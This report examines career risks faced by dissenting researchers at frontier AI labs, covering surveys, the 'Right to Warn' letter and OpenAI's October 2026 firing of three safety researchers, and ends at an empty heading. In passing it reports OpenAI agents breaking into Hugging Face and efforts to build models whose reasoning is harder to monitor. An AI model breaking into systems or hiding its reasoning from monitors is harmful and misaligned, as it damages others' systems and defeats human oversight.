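# Career risk for dissenters in a concentrated frontier AI labor market

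## What counts as dissent, and what can it cost an AI researcher?

Few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which compares how much computing power the leading developers use, covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and xAI. A researcher who falls out with one of these companies therefore has perhaps four others to apply to for the same kind of work. Because there are so few employers, dissent at a frontier developer raises career questions that it would not raise for, say, a web programmer.

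Dissent is an employee's objection to the employer's conduct. It can stay inside the company, as a memo, a question at a staff meeting or a complaint to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took security concerns to the board and says the company later fired him on a pretext. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that claim credible in his newsletter, thezvi.

Employees can also object publicly and under their own names. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute. While still employed there, Korbak had posted on Twitter, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." He added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent.

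Disclosing an objection to an outsider, such as a regulator, a journalist or an independent safety organization, can give the employer a reason for dismissal that appears unrelated to the objection, because AI companies bind their staff to confidentiality. Finally, a researcher can resign in protest and explain why. People often do more than one of these things. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter that accused the company of "recklessly racing" toward artificial general intelligence.

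Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker because the worker dissented. That motive is hard to establish, since an employer will nearly always offer another reason and outsiders seldom see enough of the file to judge between the two accounts. A chilling effect is silence among people who have not been punished but fear they will be. It can follow a dismissal even if the employer's stated reason is true, because colleagues react to what they believe happened. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction to the October dismissals thezvi reprints, warned staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment and predicted a chilling effect on "any employee dissent". Her prediction is an informed opinion. The effect would be much harder to measure, because it consists of things people decide not to say.

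### What the law lets an employer do

In most of the United States employment is at will, meaning an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or for none. Legislatures and courts have made exceptions. An employer may not dismiss someone for their race or sex, for example, and Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor-law site OnLabor, notes that an employee who loses a job for disclosing a serious risk might win a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. But he adds that existing whistleblower protections generally cover only people who report violations of law, and much of what worries AI researchers may be legal. In Britain, by contrast, an employee with two years' service (six months from January 2027) can challenge a dismissal as unfair, and the employer must then show a permitted reason, such as misconduct or redundancy, and a reasonable process. A tribunal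 that finds for the employee usually awards money and seldom gives the job back. The difference matters to AI researchers in London, which Google still describes as an important hub for its AI talent even as it concentrates its AI leadership in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

### Leaving and speaking up

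The law determines what an employer may do to a dissenter, but how much that hurts the dissenter depends largely on where they can go next. The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1970 he wrote that people unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He argued that loyalty influences which they choose.

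The original theory implies that exit and voice are substitutes, so people who can easily leave will do that instead of complaining. Airline passengers seem to behave this way. Carlson, Yeaton and Meier's *(Partial) Exit and Voice in the Labor Market* cites a 2017 finding by Gans and colleagues that airlines with less market dominance received fewer angry tweets when their performance declined, presumably because their customers could switch to another airline. Applied directly to AI labs, the theory would predict that a researcher with several job offers complains less than one with none.

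That prediction looks wrong where complaining is dangerous. Writing about East Germany in 1993, Hirschman suggested that people who had newly won the right to leave might also become more outspoken. Carlson and colleagues attribute the difference to how badly the organization can hurt the person who complains. An airline passenger risks nothing by posting an angry tweet, so she is more likely to post one if she has no other airline to turn to. A citizen of a police state, or an employee whose boss can fire her, may risk so much by complaining that she stays silent even though complaining is her only option. Having somewhere else to go lowers that risk because she can escape punishment by leaving, and because the organization has more reason to hold back when punishing her might drive others out.

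They tested the idea on Uber drivers, whom Uber could cut off without explanation. Between 2014 and 2018, its rival Lyft gained market share at different speeds in 59 US cities, so some drivers had a good alternative earlier than others. The researchers analyzed more than 600,000 posts by over 15,000 drivers on the largest online forum for ride-hail drivers. A 10 percent rise in Lyft's market share was associated with 3.6 more posts per driver in the following month, an increase of more than a quarter over the average. Drivers wrote more about signing up with Lyft, organizing and strikes, and less about Uber cutting people off.

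Only part of this carries over to AI researchers. Talking about a strike on a forum is very different from striking. A driver can also move half her hours to Lyft and keep the other half at Uber, so she still has a reason to press Uber for better terms, whereas a researcher has one full-time job and loses her standing inside the company when she leaves. Carlson and colleagues note that reputation and personal networks may discourage fast switching in other kinds of contract work. Earlier research on ordinary employees was mixed. Rusbult and colleagues found in 1988 that good alternatives raised both exit and voice, but Withey and Cooper found no link between alternatives and voice in 1989.

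Still, a named researcher who criticizes a company that can dismiss her is much closer to the driver's position than to the passenger's. Her protection is her outside option, which means the best job she could get if her current one ended, and how soon she could get it. A good outside option makes speaking up safer even if she never uses it.

### Putting a price on dissent

A simple formula shows where the outside option enters:

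expected cost = p × (E + m × w + L)

The first term, p, is the chance of losing the job because of the dissent, and should exclude the chance that the company would have let the person go anyway. E is the unvested equity lost, meaning promised shares or options that the employee forfeits if the job ends before a set date. m is the number of months without work, and w is monthly pay, best limited to cash so that equity isn't counted twice. L is the lasting loss from no longer being hired by frontier developers, measured as the gap between what the person would have earned there over the following years and what she earns elsewhere.

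A hypothetical researcher thinks a public statement carries a one-in-ten chance of dismissal. She has $2 million in unvested equity, earns $60,000 a month, would need four months to find another job, and estimates her lasting loss at $1 million. Dismissal would cost her $2,000,000 + 4 × $60,000 + $1,000,000, or $3.24 million. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the statement an expected cost of $324,000.

Her outside options affect the expected cost through m and L. If a rival lab would hire her the next day at the same pay, both fall to zero and the expected cost drops to $200,000, all of it equity. If she needed a full year to find work, the cost would rise to $372,000. In this example, a long job search matters less than the equity or the lasting loss. Different inputs could easily change that order, and for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, the months without work may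 matter far more than the lost pay suggests.

The $324,000 is an average. The hypothetical researcher has a nine in ten chance of losing nothing and a one in ten chance of losing $3.24 million. Most people would prefer a certain loss of $324,000 to that gamble, so the formula probably understates how strongly the risk deters someone with a family and a mortgage. If she resigns in protest, p rises to 1 and, if the other terms stay the same, she loses the whole $3.24 million.

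She also has to guess p, and raising that guess can produce a chilling effect. If a colleague loses his job soon after criticizing the company and she revises her guess from 0.1 to 0.2, her expected cost doubles to $648,000, even if the company's attitude to criticism has not changed. An employer that wants to undo this has to persuade its staff that the true p is low. thezvi argues that statements of support for open discussion cannot do that, since OpenAI would issue them whether or not it meant them, and that only costly or otherwise credible signals would work. The same commentary credits OpenAI with good work on this over time, because it let many employees post freely.

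The invented sums are realistic for the industry. Gantt recounts that OpenAI initially made equity worth about $1.7 million conditional on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, keeping to a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a worker promises not to criticize the employer. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the company's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, or roughly $3 million each in one year, mostly in salaries and share awards. This average covers one small office, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical employee receives, but it suggests that $2 million in unvested equity is plausible for a researcher.

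The formula counts only dismissal, but an employer can punish a dissenter in milder ways. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would ban demotion and suspension as well as discharge, along with other discrimination. If a researcher thinks that speaking up adds a 30 percent chance of missing a promotion worth $500,000 (both figures again invented), her expected loss is $150,000 even if she keeps her job. Other losses are hard to put in dollars. A manager can move her off the project she cares about, or stop asking for her view before a model's release. For someone who joined a lab to make its models safer, losing influence may matter more than losing money. It is also the easiest harm for an employer to explain as an ordinary management decision.

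### How many people face this choice

Public figures for the size of the workforce are patchy. When Wang explained why she had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, she "guesstimated" that its 1,386 signatories were about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier labs. If all the signatories work at such labs, her percentages imply a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

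The most reliable company headcount is Anthropic's. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the registration statement Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes the same number from the filing. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. The Financial Times reported in March 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

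OpenAI and Anthropic together employ 9,800 people by the latest reported counts, or 13,300 if OpenAI met its target and Anthropic did not grow. The large missing count is Google DeepMind's. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI and Anthropic "still well behind" it in staff. If Google DeepMind employs even 5,000 people, which is an assumption, the three companies have between 14,800 and 18,300, not counting Meta and xAI. Wang's range therefore looks somewhat low for the whole workforce by late 2026. Her 1,386 signatories would be about 7 percent of a workforce of 20,000.

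These totals are not directly comparable. OpenAI's headcount includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may sit outside the AI division, a problem Epoch AI notes in its *AI companies* data, and companies differ in how much work they outsource. The totals also include people who are not researchers. When Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements, sales and related roles made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Openings show where a company is growing, and its existing staff may be divided differently, but the number of people who could move from building models at one frontier developer to building them at another is clearly much smaller than the total headcount.

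## Which AI researchers have said that speaking up would harm their careers?

Fear of retaliation is hard to document because the researchers who feel it most have the best reason to keep quiet. Even saying publicly that an employer punishes critics is a criticism of that employer. Much of the evidence comes from former employees and from current ones who would not give their names. The rest comes from surveys and from campaigners who talk to staff in private. These sources vary a lot in quality and describe several different fears.

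### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known statement is Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published on 4 June. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. Their only sentence about their own careers begins "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" and gives the history of such cases in the industry as the reason. They did not list the cases, say which of them were afraid, or specify what form the retaliation might take.

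Seven of the 13 signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was still at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signers were all current or former OpenAI staff. That brings the total from OpenAI to eleven, which matches TIME's count, though some accounts incorrectly say nine.

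| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. If the six anonymous signers had been picked at random from the thirteen, they would have included at least four of the five current employees about 9 percent of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but the group is very small. Nanda may have felt safer than the other current employees because most of the signers came from a different company, and readers would probably take the letter as a complaint about that company.

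The two former employees' anonymity is harder to explain, because OpenAI could no longer fire them. They may have feared retaliation that could still affect them after leaving, such as a bad reference, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Or they may have wanted to avoid reporters.

The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to promise not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, so the signers seem to have feared losing more than the unvested shares people ordinarily forfeit when they leave. Kokotajlo had faced something close to this in the exit terms OpenAI first set for him.

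They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. The request for anonymity suggests they did not fully trust their own boards to protect them. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

An employer could fairly reply to this last demand that dismissing someone for a leak is ordinary discipline. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from late 2025, describes executives' worry that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The signers had partly answered this objection in advance by accepting that staff should not release confidential material unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, concerns should go through it first.

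### A tester who went to the board

While the letter's signers described a fear, podcast host Nathan Labenz says OpenAI dismissed him from its GPT-4 red team for raising concerns. OpenAI had asked the team to probe the model for dangerous behavior. Labenz came to think that the project had problems with its size and quality, and that OpenAI's early safety measures were ineffective. He talked to friends in the AI safety community, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He told the story in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode with Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports concerned insiders at AI companies.

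Unlike most of the evidence, this is a first-person account from a named source, but it gives only one side of a dispute. OpenAI could have made the same decision for a different reason, if it considered the conversations with friends a breach of confidentiality. Labenz lost a place in a testing program, which is much less than the salary and equity a frontier researcher could lose.

His case still matters to employees because he used a channel inside the company. Koch says in the same episode that the vast majority of people his organization talked to think of raising a concern internally first, and see going to a regulator as a much larger step. If someone can lose their place for going to the board, the step most people regard as safe is risky too. Labenz mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also took concerns to OpenAI's board, as another case that makes insiders unsure what would happen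 to them.

### Fears that staff shared in private

In the months before the letter, Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department on the national security risks of AI. Gladstone passed on some of the staff's worries without naming them or their employers. One person described what the report called a "lax approach to safety". Another thought that their lab could not contain a highly capable system, though it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff at the labs privately thought that security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the models.

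Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, asked Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, about these people. Harris said that many of them were wrestling with the likelihood that they would lose their ability to influence key decisions later if they blew the whistle publicly. He did not mention dismissal, blacklisting or money. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Perrigo's requests for comment.

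This evidence comes from people in a position to know, but it reaches the public third-hand. The employees spoke to Gladstone, Harris summarized what they said, and Perrigo paraphrased Harris. "Many" could mean ten people or fifty, and the 200 interviewees included experts who did not work at these companies. Gladstone was also recommending government action, and reports of worried insiders supported its case. None of this makes Harris's account wrong, and the fear he describes is believable.

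Fear of losing influence can also keep a person silent for a long time. Suppose a researcher objects to how her company is testing its next model but keeps quiet to save her standing for a more important decision she expects in a year. When that decision comes, she expects an even bigger one a year later and waits again for the same reason. She might be right every time, since influence inside a lab may be worth more than one public protest. But she would find it hard to tell whether she would ever use the influence she was saving.

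An insider whom AIWI interviewed similarly expected that using the official reporting channels would have subtle, indirect consequences, and thought open retaliation such as dismissal was less likely. Another insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. These are two anonymous people selected by an organization that campaigns for better whistleblower protection, but they work in the industry and were talking about their own prospects.

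On LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* wrote that most OpenAI staff who worried about existential risk and left did so because they "felt sidelined/unhappy and chose to leave". The commenter thought this was bad but quite different from being forced out. A reply asked whether someone who worked consistently on that kind of risk, with no benefit to capabilities or short-term product safety, wouldn't end up without resources or a job. The exchange was informal, and neither side gave figures. If the first commenter is right, though, a count of dismissals would miss most of the people whose views hurt them at work.

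### The private chats of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026. Researchers at several companies then began exchanging views in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times. The report was based on accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. A colleague remarked that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying.

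According to the report, workers used encrypted chats to organize and raise awareness of the risks of AI. The encryption isn't necessarily a sign of fear. Some of the conversations took place in office messaging channels, which an employer can generally read, and six of the sources said that workers were urging top executives to pause development. People who were badly afraid of their bosses would probably have avoided both. Encryption also keeps conversations away from journalists and rival companies, and many people in the industry use encrypted apps for everything.

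Still, the colleagues had agreed with Coxon before he resigned and had said so only in the group chat. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they "were very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". This is a fear about their reputation among fellow researchers as well as employers. A researcher whose peers think she is too alarmist may get less attention for her papers and no offers to join good projects, even if no manager decides to punish her.

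Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview about the beliefs of AI researchers, similarly reports that "doomer", a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. If that is accurate, caution carried a stigma that no company policy could remove. It also suggests that the stigma could fade quickly once enough respected people voiced the same concerns, which is roughly what Leahy thought was happening when he spoke of "a bit of a dam break".

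### What the surveys measured

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 26 October 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said this had happened more than once. When asked why they had stayed silent, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent named fear of losing equity or vesting.

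The headline result covers more than safety, because the question was about "safety, capability, or accuracy concerns". The 82 percent would include both an engineer who let a doubtful accuracy figure pass in a sales presentation and a researcher who kept quiet about a model they thought was too dangerous to release. Nearly a quarter of respondents also said that their company overstated what its AI could do, so unease about marketing may account for some of the silence. The survey therefore does not establish that 82 percent kept quiet about safety.

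The agency asked why people had stayed silent, so the 42 and 40 percent are probably shares of the silent group. In that case, about 34 percent of all respondents feared blacklisting and about 33 percent feared for their equity. The share of the silent group who gave neither reason is between 18 percent, if nobody gave both, and 58 percent, if the two groups overlapped as much as possible. Some people must therefore have had other motives, perhaps an awkward relationship with a manager or a wish not to hold up the meeting.

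Whether these results apply to frontier developers depends on who answered the survey. The label "AI workers" could cover a machine learning engineer at a bank, a contractor who labels data or the marketing staff of a small start-up, as well as a researcher at Anthropic. A large sample would not solve this problem, because the margin of error applies only to the population from which the agency drew its sample. For the 82 percent figure, that margin is about 7.5 percentage points with 100 randomly chosen respondents and about 2.4 with 1,000. A survey that attracted people with a grievance would give a high figure at any size. To learn about frontier researchers, one would need their answers reported separately.

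It isn't clear in which direction their answers would differ. An engineer who builds AI tools for banks has thousands of possible employers, who are unlikely to all agree to shun her. A frontier researcher has about five, which makes blacklisting more plausible. But those five compete hard for a small number of people, and a company that needs a particular skill may overlook a candidate's opinions. This uncertainty matters because, among these sources, only the Movchan survey gives a figure for blacklisting, and its respondents may be mostly people outside frontier developers. Neither the "Right to Warn" signers nor Harris mentioned blacklisting.

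Mousicos also reports that 72 percent of respondents would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. That is far above the share of frontier lab staff who, by Jasmine Wang's guess, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The gap is not a good measure of how many people agree in private but are afraid to sign, because the two groups may barely overlap and the two proposals differ. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and many people who like a petition never get around to signing it.

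AIWI has surveyed a more relevant group, employees of frontier developers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of them did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and more than 90 percent could not name any organization that supports whistleblowers. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that regulators would understand their concerns or act on them. Labenz, who presented the results, donates to AIWI and helps it raise money.

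Those answers describe confusion and a sense of futility more than fear. An employee who expects a regulator to misunderstand her has little reason to make a report, even if her job is safe. This makes all silence in the industry harder to interpret. Stronger protection should get more people to speak if they are keeping quiet out of fear for their careers, but if they think nobody competent is listening, it would change little until there was a competent regulator. Many employees probably have both thoughts, and separating them would take a well-designed survey.

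AIWI has developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, that directly asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up. To screen out outsiders, AIWI looks at how respondents reached the survey and includes small questions about the industry that only an insider would be likely to answer correctly. It also checks completed forms for contradictions. AIWI plans to publish a report and says it will not rank companies.

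Respondents choose whether to take part, which could skew the results in either direction. Unhappy employees have more reason to respond, but the most frightened may not trust any survey. AIWI tries to reassure them by making every question optional, including the one about their employer, and advising anyone on a work computer to switch to a personal device. It also promises that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fakes, an inconsistency that a cautious security engineer would notice.

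### What advocates add

Groups that campaign for whistleblower protection often state as fact that AI employees fear retaliation. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, which argues for new legal protection, cites the thirteen "Right to Warn" signatories and adds that anonymous surveys show that employees fear retaliation. The surveys would be weak support for this claim if the respondents already wanted protection. The document also argues that AI employees have to rely on patchy state laws, which leaves them unsure whether they would be protected. That uncertainty could discourage employees from reporting concerns even at a company that had never punished anyone.

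Transformer argues that OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy may not reassure staff enough to come forward, because most of them work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. The internal channels run through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute, so employees might well hesitate to use them. This argument gives reasons for staff to fear speaking up, but it isn't evidence that they do.

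In the same article, Koch said that an AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. The company may have had a legal complaint that Koch did not describe, and sending a letter to a campaign group is different from punishing an employee. Still, an employee who heard about the letter could reasonably wonder how the company would react if she made the same request.

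### Staff who spoke openly

Some current employees have voiced serious concerns under their own names. The Irish Times reported that in the week Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought AI companies should "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". In the same month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published video testimonies from named current employees.

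In July 2026, employees of several large AI companies called in a letter on the US government to take a more cautious approach to AI. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reports that vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter. These vice presidents either did not expect to suffer for supporting it or thought doing so was worth the consequences. Either way, their support is evidence against the idea that fear silences everyone at a frontier developer.

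But they took less risk than their words suggest. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch were talking about AI or the industry as a whole, and in the quoted remarks none of them accused their own employer of misconduct or revealed anything confidential. Their chief executives were making similar statements, so it would have been odd for OpenAI or Anthropic to punish a safety researcher for expressing the same views. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and in the week of Coxon's resignation he told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress.

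Gladstone's interviewees made complaints that were more dangerous for their employers, about particular failings at their own labs such as weak containment and poor security, and they made them only in private. This difference could arise because specific criticism feels riskier than general alarm. It could also arise from confidentiality duties, since an employee may publish her estimate of the chance of human extinction but usually not the weaknesses in her company's security.

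The people who spoke openly also cannot represent those who stayed silent. Someone with savings, a strong reputation and a manager who agrees with her risks less by speaking than a new hire whose family depends on the job. The "Right to Warn" signers did not mention visas, and neither did Harris or the employees quoted in September. But a researcher whose right to stay in the country depended on her employer would have had one of the strongest reasons not to sign an open letter or talk to a reporter, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that visa holders are not worried.

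How risky speaking up seems can also change within weeks. In September Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". By October, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, she was warning of a chilling effect. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had publicly given much the same estimate of the risk as Hubinger.

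## What happened when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026?

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026, after an investigation into a leak. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI was punishing them for their safety work. Much of the dispute is about what they told one outside researcher and whether they had permission, and little of the evidence on either point is public.

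### Their jobs at OpenAI

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a week after losing their jobs, describes their work at the company. Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, worked on monitoring chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. He also investigated why this had become harder in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which was then used in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. Balesni, who had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, tested OpenAI's models for misaligned behavior.

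Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 position paper arguing that AI companies should keep the chain of thought readable. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI. All three researchers had recently voiced alarm in public, but inside the company they were arguing more specifically about which model designs OpenAI should avoid and how much outsiders should be allowed to see.

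### From the Hugging Face hack to a leak investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and made Korbak the technical point of contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs.

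The most detailed account of what followed is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the scope of METR's work. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

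Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about model designs. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies had discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

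On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others. The investigators asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

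About a week after the interviews, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. According to a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints, the company's head of safety told Korbak that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The news reached the press the same day. OpenAI didn't name the researchers, but a Wall Street Journal reporter soon did, as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* recounts. The three say they had not told the media.

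### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and posted it on 8 October. They urged OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to outside experts. They also asked the company to clarify what contact with outside safety groups it allows, but they didn't ask for their jobs back.

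OpenAI had already circulated a staff memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company posted that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not identify the information. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said the three had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

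OpenAI has mostly discussed the researchers as a group, whereas each of them reports a separate explanation:

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the sole reason for the firings |
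| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had authorization, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

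Korbak wrote in October that OpenAI gave him "no details on what I said or did or when" and put nothing in writing. He and Balesni later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages as a reason, but they say they never got a written account of which information they had supposedly mishandled.

OpenAI's comment about Wang is hard to interpret. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and says she asked the company to remove it almost a year before her dismissal. If OpenAI had no problem with that access, it may have objected to her opening particular emails, or to something she did afterward. She says she didn't share the contents of the sensitive email with anyone. In the letter, the three also address rumors that one or more of them had shared a board-level memo. They call this a mistaken assumption and say nobody at OpenAI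 raised it with them.

### How strong is the case for retaliation?

Both sides agree that the researchers had contact with outsiders, that at least some of it was on Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether any of this broke a rule and whether confidential information got out. All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter, the researchers describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI developed its policies as it went along. If so, OpenAI and Korbak could sincerely disagree about whether he broke its rules.

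Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation file and the messages, some of which are gone. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is plausible, since an old chat about an AI company's security failures would be useful to a hacker. But an employee who deletes messages during sensitive work also loses evidence that could have cleared her, and an investigator can't tell whether she was being careful or hiding a leak.

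In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons OpenAI gave were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed between people fired at the same hour. I give the timing less weight, because a single leak investigation could easily find different misconduct by each person and end with three dismissals at once.

The weakness of the reasons for the firings matters more. The search for The Information's source led investigators to the three researchers' phones, but OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being that source.

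The timing also drew criticism. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing makes the company look inconsistent, but the leak investigation had begun before the signing.

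OpenAI seems unlikely to have fired the three just for their opinions. Hundreds of its employees had signed the same petition as Wang, and there is no sign that it dismissed them in large numbers. Contact with outside safety groups is a more plausible cause, at least for Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI treats some of that contact as misconduct and the researchers regard it as part of their jobs, so the same conversations could support either side's account. Balesni has also considered a less sinister explanation, writing in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

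### Why an unexplained dismissal deters colleagues

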